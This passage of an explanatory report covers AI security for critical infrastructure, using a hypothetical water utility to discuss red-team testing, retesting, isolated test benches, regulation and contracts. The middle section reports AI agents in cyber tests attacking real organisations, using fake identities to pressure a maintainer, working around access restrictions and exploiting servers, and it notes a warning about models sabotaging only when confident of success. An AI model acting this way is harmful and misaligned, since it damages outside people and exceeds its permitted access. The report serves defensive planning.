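AI-Infra-Guard covers more than 75 AI products with over 1,400 vulnerability rules, and has at least 26 jailbreak techniques and 16 datasets for testing models. These figures don't measure what share of real flaws it finds. The strength of evidence for its findings also varies, because it may have confirmed a flaw directly, matched a version number or only inferred a problem. None of the four layers includes the technician or the pump, so the utility would have to test those itself.

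#### What does a clean result show?

A clean result shows that these testers didn't find a serious weakness in this version of the system with the time and access they had. This is useful evidence if the testers are good. The utility can check how good they are by planting ten flaws without telling them where. If the testers find only six, they could easily have missed a real flaw too.

Finding nothing can also mean that the search was too narrow. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 records of AI tests for cases where a model had broken into real systems. The scan found three cases but missed a set of records from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

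The model's behaviour during a test may not be typical either. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found no confirmed sabotage when it tested four models as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab. But it warned that its method might miss a sophisticated model that attempted sabotage only when confident of success. For an ordinary pump assistant, the more likely problem is that the testers' forged bulletins are less convincing than a criminal's.

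### When should the operator test again?

An AI system can change without the operator doing anything. The vendor may replace the model behind a cloud service, and the assistant will look the same. CISA also warns of drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because new data no longer resemble its training data. Changes to the process can also cause drift.

The utility should keep its test questions and attacks so it can repeat them after each update. Suppose the old version answered 470 of 500 questions correctly and the new version answered 480. The update may have fixed 22 answers and made 12 correct ones wrong. If one of those 12 is the temperature at which a pump must stop, the utility should reject the update despite the better score.

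Operators need to ask each important question several times, because a language model can answer it differently each time. An assistant that gets a question wrong 10% of the time has a 90% chance of passing one run, a 59% chance of passing all of five runs and a 12% chance of passing all of 20.

Repeating every test after every change would be too slow. The utility could match the tests to the change:

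| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | All saved questions and attacks, then a short period of shadow operation |
| New document source | Tests with forged and contradictory documents |
| New tool or wider permissions | Red teaming of everything the agent can now do |
| New pump or valve | Bench timing and the calculation of the fallback's threshold |

If the vendor updates the model every month and retesting takes three weeks, the utility will be testing most of the time. It could negotiate a contract that lets it stay on a tested version and move to a new one twice a year. Urgent security fixes would need a shorter test and a way to restore the old version. CISA also recommends requiring vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Such a notice should trigger a retest even if the system hasn't changed, because the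 original tests evidently missed the problem.

### Why do good research results fail to transfer?

Thapa and colleagues found that researchers usually test AI security under different conditions from those in which operators have to use it. Researchers can typically repeat an experiment offline, inspect the data and define what the attacker can do. Operators have to keep the service running, often with old equipment, vendor products they can't inspect and only a few hours a year for testing.

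The mismatch takes a different form for each of their five risk dynamics:

- **Tempo.** Researchers measure how fast AI can attack, while defenders have to wait for people to check alarms and approve a response.
- **Visibility.** Researchers can often examine a model and its data, but an operator may not know what is inside the product.
- **Scope.** A laboratory system has clear boundaries. A real one shares data and suppliers with other organisations.
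- **Oversight.** An experiment may assume that a person can overrule the AI. In practice, that person needs the time, information and authority to do it.
- **Capacity.** A research prototype may need experts and tools that a small operator lacks.

A defence that needs frequent retraining and full access to the model could do very well in a paper's tests but be useless to a utility that rents its assistant from a vendor. Thapa and colleagues caution that the number of published sources on a problem doesn't show how common the problem is.

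#### Five criteria for the maintenance assistant

Thapa and colleagues derive five criteria for judging whether a security measure is likely to work in critical infrastructure. They describe these as analytical requirements, not a complete compliance framework. The utility could use the measurements below to apply the criteria to a copy of its maintenance assistant. The pass marks are invented.

| Criterion | Measurement | Example pass mark |
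|---|---|---|
| Detection-to-containment latency | Plant a false temperature limit, then time how long staff take to notice it, block the source and confirm that no open work order uses it | 60 minutes |
| Explainability and interpretability | Give technicians 20 good and 20 bad recommendations with the assistant's explanations, and count how many of each they accept | At least 18 good, at most 2 bad |
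| Adversarial robustness | Combine a forged bulletin with false vibration readings during a simulated busy shift, and count dangerous work orders that staff approve | None in 30 trials |
| Supply-chain risk mitigation | Name a "compromised" software library, then time how long staff take to find out whether the assistant uses it and restore a safe version | 4 hours |
| Incident response | Switch the assistant off without warning, then check whether staff can keep urgent repairs going and recover the records an investigator would need | No urgent repair delayed, all records from the past 30 days recovered |

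Timing for the first measurement starts when the false limit enters the system, not when an alarm sounds. Even if a detector responds in a second, it fails if nobody understands the alarm until the next day.

The second measurement tests whether explanations help people make decisions, which is what Thapa and colleagues mean by the criterion. It has to include good recommendations as well as bad ones, because otherwise a technician who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

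The third test combines attacks. A technician might reject a forged bulletin that contradicts the vibration readings but believe it if someone has also altered the readings to match. Even 30 trials without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 10%, so operators also need permission limits and physical protections.

The fourth requires an accurate list of components, which the vendor may not supply. The fifth partly tests the operator's record-keeping, since an investigator will need the prompts, retrieved documents, outputs and permissions from the day of the incident.

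### Keeping attacking agents off real networks

Red teams get more realistic results from capable AI agents, but those agents can attack the wrong target. AISI learned this in July 2026 while testing seven models on simulated networks. It had given the models internet access and disabled the safeguards against misuse to measure their full abilities.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

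Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five. This rate doesn't apply to ordinary use because the conditions were unusual. Faulty instructions also made some of the tasks seem impossible to solve within the rules, but agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too.

AISI stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the first security alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, because it had no monitoring on the tests as they ran. Under Thapa and colleagues' first criterion, the response took about three days, not one hour.

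Telling an agent to stay within the test isn't enough. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the scenario in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

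An operator also can't assume that a test is offline just because someone intended it to be. In the four break-ins that Anthropic found in its records, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

Agents can also cause trouble in less aggressive tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around access restrictions or used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

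AISI and Anthropic both changed how they test. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, then tightened internet controls, added real-time monitoring and reviewed the design of its tests. It announced on 1 October that most testing could resume (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

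The water utility's test bench needs the same separation on a smaller scale. It should have no route to the plant, the office network or the open internet, and should use invented passwords and documents. If the attacking model runs in a vendor's cloud, the bench needs one connection, through a gateway that passes messages only to that model. Before each test, someone should try to reach an outside website and a real controller from the bench, and both attempts should fail. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, but the utility can download the tools beforehand, check them and copy them to the bench.

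## What do laws and standards require, and who is responsible?

In the United States, the hypothetical water utility could ignore most official advice on AI security without breaking federal law. A similar utility in the European Union may already have binding security duties, and some of its AI could come under stricter rules in December 2027.

| Rule or guidance | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|
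| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Suppliers and users of certain AI systems, from December 2027 |
| EU NIS2 directive | Operators of essential services, through national laws |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly manufacturers of products with digital elements, in stages until December 2027 |
| US grid security standards | Companies that run the high-voltage grid |
| US water law | Water systems serving more than 3,300 people, which must assess their risks |
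| CISA's directive on patching, BOD 26-04 | Federal civilian agencies |
| CISA's joint guidance, NIST's draft profile and the AI security baseline from ETSI, a European standards body | Nobody, unless a contract or regulator requires it |

The last row can still matter in practice. The utility's insurer, for instance, could make CISA's advice a condition of cover.

### Which AI is high-risk under EU law?

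The AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in medical devices and other products covered by certain EU safety laws, the duties start on 2 August 2028. AI in machinery will mostly fall under separate machinery rules, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

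A safety component now means a component meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. Draft European Commission guidelines, as summarised in McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, also require the operator to be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU law, so the same AI at an undesignated utility would fall outside this category.

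If the water utility were in the EU and had that designation, its AI might be classified like this:

| AI component | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that searches pump manuals | No | It supports technicians and doesn't directly protect equipment |
| Tool that sorts security alerts | No | The draft excludes AI used only for cybersecurity |
| Scheduler that saves electricity, with a separate float switch | No | Other equipment prevents an overflow |
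| Model that stops the pumps when it predicts an overflow | Yes | Its purpose is to prevent physical harm |

The float switch could therefore affect the scheduler's legal classification as well as physical safety. In one of the draft's examples, a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines isn't high-risk if existing safety systems keep working independently. If the utility removed the switch and relied on the scheduler to stop the pumps, the scheduler would probably become high-risk.

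This narrow definition spares operators paperwork for harmless tools, but it probably also excludes an assistant whose bad advice leads a tired employee to take a dangerous step, as in the grid scenario described earlier.

Systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, so a town-owned utility would need to check whether it counts as a public authority. Cooley says the exemption covers a type and model, not just individual units. A vendor could therefore keep selling an old design after the deadline without meeting the new rules, which gives it a reason to avoid major improvements.

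### What does Article 15 require?

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk AI. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 15*, suppliers must:

- state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions
- make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with a backup or fail-safe plan
- limit feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning is misled by its own earlier output
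- protect it against outsiders who try to change its behaviour, including by corrupting training data or models or by designing inputs that cause mistakes.

The article doesn't mention prompt injection by name, but a forged bulletin that changes an AI's output is clearly an outsider's attempt to change the AI's behaviour.

Article 15 also sets no specific minimum level of protection, requiring only that it be "appropriate" to the risks. In the Google DeepMind tests described earlier, the strongest model withstood every attack in 66% of scenarios, and the article doesn't establish whether that would be enough for a water plant. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues found shortcomings in these provisions and argued that the law's terms need to match machine-learning research more closely.

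Operators also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must monitor a high-risk system and suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. A utility can safely suspend the AI only if it can run the plant without it, so it needs something like the fixed rule in the tank's PLC.

### Security duties that apply sooner

NIS2 covers sectors such as energy, transport, banking, health and water, but generally not small organisations. It requires operators to manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and makes senior managers responsible for approving and overseeing the measures taken. These duties apply to any AI component in the operator's systems, whether or not the AI Act classes it as high-risk.

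EU countries had until 17 October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law. Only four met the deadline, and the Commission has taken France and Spain to court over the delay, according to Brussels Signal's *EU takes France and Spain to court over cybersecurity law delay* (2026). A proposal to amend NIS2, described in the European Parliament's *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures*, would simplify compliance and reduce overlaps with other laws.

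The Cyber Resilience Act instead applies mainly to manufacturers. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027, but its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and cover products already on the market, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11 2026* (2026).

Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in a controller and makes a high-risk AI system behave dangerously. If this happened in 2028, three sets of reporting duties could apply:

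| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | A flaw that attackers are exploiting | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available |
| NIS2 | Operator | A significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| AI Act | Operator | A serious incident involving high-risk AI | Immediately, to the AI's provider first and then to others including the authorities |

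The first row's deadlines come from the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, they run from when the manufacturer learns of the attack, and a customer's complaint is enough to start them. The utility should therefore tell the manufacturer promptly and record when it did.

The law leaves a gap for old equipment. Addleshaw Goddard explains that after support for a product ends, the manufacturer must keep reporting exploited flaws but no longer has a duty to handle vulnerabilities. The utility might learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its 15-year-old PLC and still never get a patch.

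The amended AI Act treats a high-risk AI system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. The supplier must still meet the accuracy and robustness requirements separately.

### How do US rules for the grid and water differ?

The US high-voltage grid has had mandatory cybersecurity standards for well over a decade. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, a federal regulator approves them, and violations can bring fines of more than $1 million a day. The standards mostly don't cover the local lines that deliver electricity to homes.

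NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards focus on how a device could affect the grid. A central test is whether its loss or misuse could harm reliable operation within 15 minutes. An AI system that directly controls a large power plant could easily meet this test. A tool that forecasts next week's demand probably wouldn't, though separate rules may protect sensitive grid data it reads.

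For the more important systems, the standards include these duties:

- **Patching.** Companies must check for new security patches at least every 35 days. Within another 35 days they must install each relevant patch or write a dated plan to reduce the risk.
- **Remote access.** Companies must be able to see when a vendor is connected and cut the connection.
- **Suppliers.** Companies need a plan for managing risks from the products they buy, including how vendors will tell them about security incidents and known flaws.

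The patching rule gives companies up to 70 days to install a patch or write a plan, while CISA's directive allows three days for the most urgent flaws. Seventy days is slow if attackers can exploit a flaw on the first day, but it lets engineers use compensating controls until they can safely restart equipment.

Water systems have far fewer federal duties. A 2018 law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to electronic systems, write an emergency plan, and review both every five years. The law doesn't set a patching deadline or require them to monitor vendors' connections. A covered grid company might be breaking a rule if it couldn't see its contractor's modem, but the water utility might only be not following recommended practice. Some states add their own requirements.

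In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two water industry associations challenged the policy in court, arguing that the agency had bypassed the proper process and that the policy would burden small systems with costs. A court suspended the policy, and the agency withdrew it that October. The objection about cost was reasonable, but the withdrawal left those systems without a federal minimum for cybersecurity.

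#### What does the 2026 executive order require?

The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires nothing of private infrastructure operators. It directs federal agencies to protect their own systems and to help operators such as "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get security tools. It also creates a voluntary clearinghouse that operators can join to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

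The order's early-access scheme for powerful models is voluntary too, though the government would help developers choose which trusted partners get access. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* says the administration generally prefers cooperation to mandates. That approach makes sense if operators mainly lack tools, but it does little about operators that have the tools and don't use them.

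### Why are there so few standards for AI in OT?

A law can require "appropriate" security and leave the details to technical standards. Under the AI Act, a supplier that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. European standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025, which is one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one harmonised standard as published, on quality management at AI suppliers. The rest are still in development.

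ETSI's baseline standard, EN 304 223, is already available. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. They include tracking components, securing suppliers, testing, monitoring behaviour and making sure people can oversee the system. The standard is voluntary, and following it doesn't give a supplier the AI Act's presumption of compliance.

The ETSI standard is for AI in general, so it would help the water utility ask who can change a model, but not how quickly a fallback must close a valve. The main industrial security standards, the IEC 62443 series, deal with controllers and plant networks in detail, but most parts predate the use of language models in industry.

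An operator therefore has to combine the two and do its own engineering for whatever they don't cover. CISA warns that operators may need a robust record of an AI's decisions to comply with regulations, and that this record can be hard to produce. Without an agreed standard, the operator and its regulator may disagree about what the record should contain.

### Who is responsible when something goes wrong?

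CISA compares AI in a plant to cloud computing, where the provider and the customer each secure part of the system. It advises operators to define these roles with every company involved. The division below is a reasonable starting point because each party is responsible for what it can control.

| Party | What it should do | How it could fail the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Test the model, disclose known weaknesses and warn customers about changes | A new version accepts false corrections more often |
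| Equipment vendor | Secure the product around the model, patch it and list its components | An update turns on an AI feature without notice |
| Integrator | Record every connection and account, and remove temporary ones | The contractor leaves a modem on the PLC |
| Operator | Decide what the AI may do, test it, train staff and keep a fallback | One person has to approve 200 pump changes a day |

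Some failures involve every party. Suppose a forged bulletin makes the assistant recommend the wrong stopping temperature, and a pump burns out. The developer's model repeated the bulletin's figure, the vendor's software didn't check it, the integrator connected an unprotected document folder, and the utility's technician accepted the advice. If the contracts only require each company to "follow good practice", each can blame the others.

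Under the AI Act, an operator that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk is treated as its new provider and takes on a provider's legal duties. The water utility might do this by connecting a general-purpose assistant to the pumps as an emergency shutdown system. The original supplier would normally have to share technical documents, known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. The utility should check the contract for this exclusion before connecting the assistant.

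The amended Act also requires suppliers of AI models and components for high-risk systems to agree in writing with the system's provider on what help they will give. The exemption for free, open-source tools doesn't cover general-purpose models, so a vendor that builds a high-risk product on a downloaded model could struggle to get such an agreement.

#### Which contract terms matter?

CISA's recommended contract terms are most useful when they say exactly what will happen and when. The deadlines in this table are examples.

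| Term | Too vague | More useful |
|---|---|---|
| Component list | The vendor supplies a list at purchase | The vendor updates it with each release and says within a day whether a newly compromised component is in the product |
| Notice of faults | The vendor reports security flaws | It also reports signs that the AI gives dangerous advice, even if no attacker is involved |
| Data use | The vendor keeps data confidential | It states where data is stored and can't train on it without written permission |
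| Switching AI off | The vendor can disable AI on request | The utility can do it on site, and the product's basic functions and support continue |

An ordinary software component list may leave out details that matter for AI. CISA says the minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software, though the G7 countries have discussed additions. So the utility should ask separately which model the product uses, where it runs and who can change it.

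The data term has to apply before training starts, because deleting the original data later doesn't remove what the model learned from it. CISA notes that a model may retain readings such as pressure and flow in statistical form for longer than the operator would have kept them.

Contracts also offer limited protection. Suppose the assistant costs $20,000 a year and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If bad advice destroys a $40,000 pump and leads to $200,000 in emergency water deliveries, the utility must pay the remaining $220,000. A small customer may not be able to negotiate a higher cap. Ten utilities buying together would have more bargaining power, but even full compensation wouldn't prevent the water shortage.

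### Who may supply AI for sensitive systems?

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that the chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to develop American alternatives.

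Companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Running one on site also keeps plant data away from the developer, but the model could still contain a hidden backdoor.

The Chinese models' poor results in the DeepMind tests are another reason for caution. But the tests included no American open-weight models, so they don't show that Chinese models are weaker than similar American ones. A ban based on origin would address possible interference by a foreign government, but it wouldn't ensure that the replacement model resists a forged bulletin.

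Anthropic, an American supplier, wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

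The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A military that relies on a model has good reason to make sure the supplier can't restrict the model during an operation. But a federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

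The two disputes give operators reasons to make different choices. Downloading a model removes the supplier's continuing control over it, while renting one from a trusted company reduces concern about its origin. An American open-weight model could address both concerns if it performed well enough and resisted manipulation.

For an ordinary water utility, the practical risk is that a model it depends on becomes unavailable for legal or political reasons. The utility could require the vendor to support a second model and run its saved tests on both models.

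### Who would pay for small operators' defences?

Security has fixed costs that are much harder for small utilities to bear. Suppose an engineer costs $150,000 a year:

| Utility | Its share of the cost | Households | Cost per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large city, with its own engineer | $150,000 | 300,000 | $0.50 |
| Town, sharing with nine other utilities | $15,000 | 5,000 | $3 |
| Village, sharing with nine other utilities | $15,000 | 300 | $50 |

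Even with sharing, each village household pays 100 times as much as a city household. The village could pay less if the ten utilities split the cost in proportion to population, but its neighbours would then subsidise it. Otherwise the money has to come from the state, the federal government or companies such as OpenAI that offer subsidised tools.

The June executive order doesn't settle this. It depends on Congress for funding, and its grants section concerns applicants that develop AI to find software flaws. It's unclear whether a utility that needs someone to change default passwords would qualify.

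In its November report, the OT Cyber Coalition argues that keeping essential services running should be a central aim of US policy on AI security. Its 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration cover basic security and resilience as well as AI-enabled defences. Any new federal programmes would presumably shift some of the cost from local customers to taxpayers.

The coalition is an industry group founded in 2022 by Claroty, Forescout, Honeywell, Nozomi Networks and Tenable, all of which sell security products or industrial technology. Companies like these know the problems well, but they would also benefit if the government paid more utilities to buy such products.

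Lawmakers could reduce that conflict by letting small utilities spend grants on staff, training and spare controllers as well as software.
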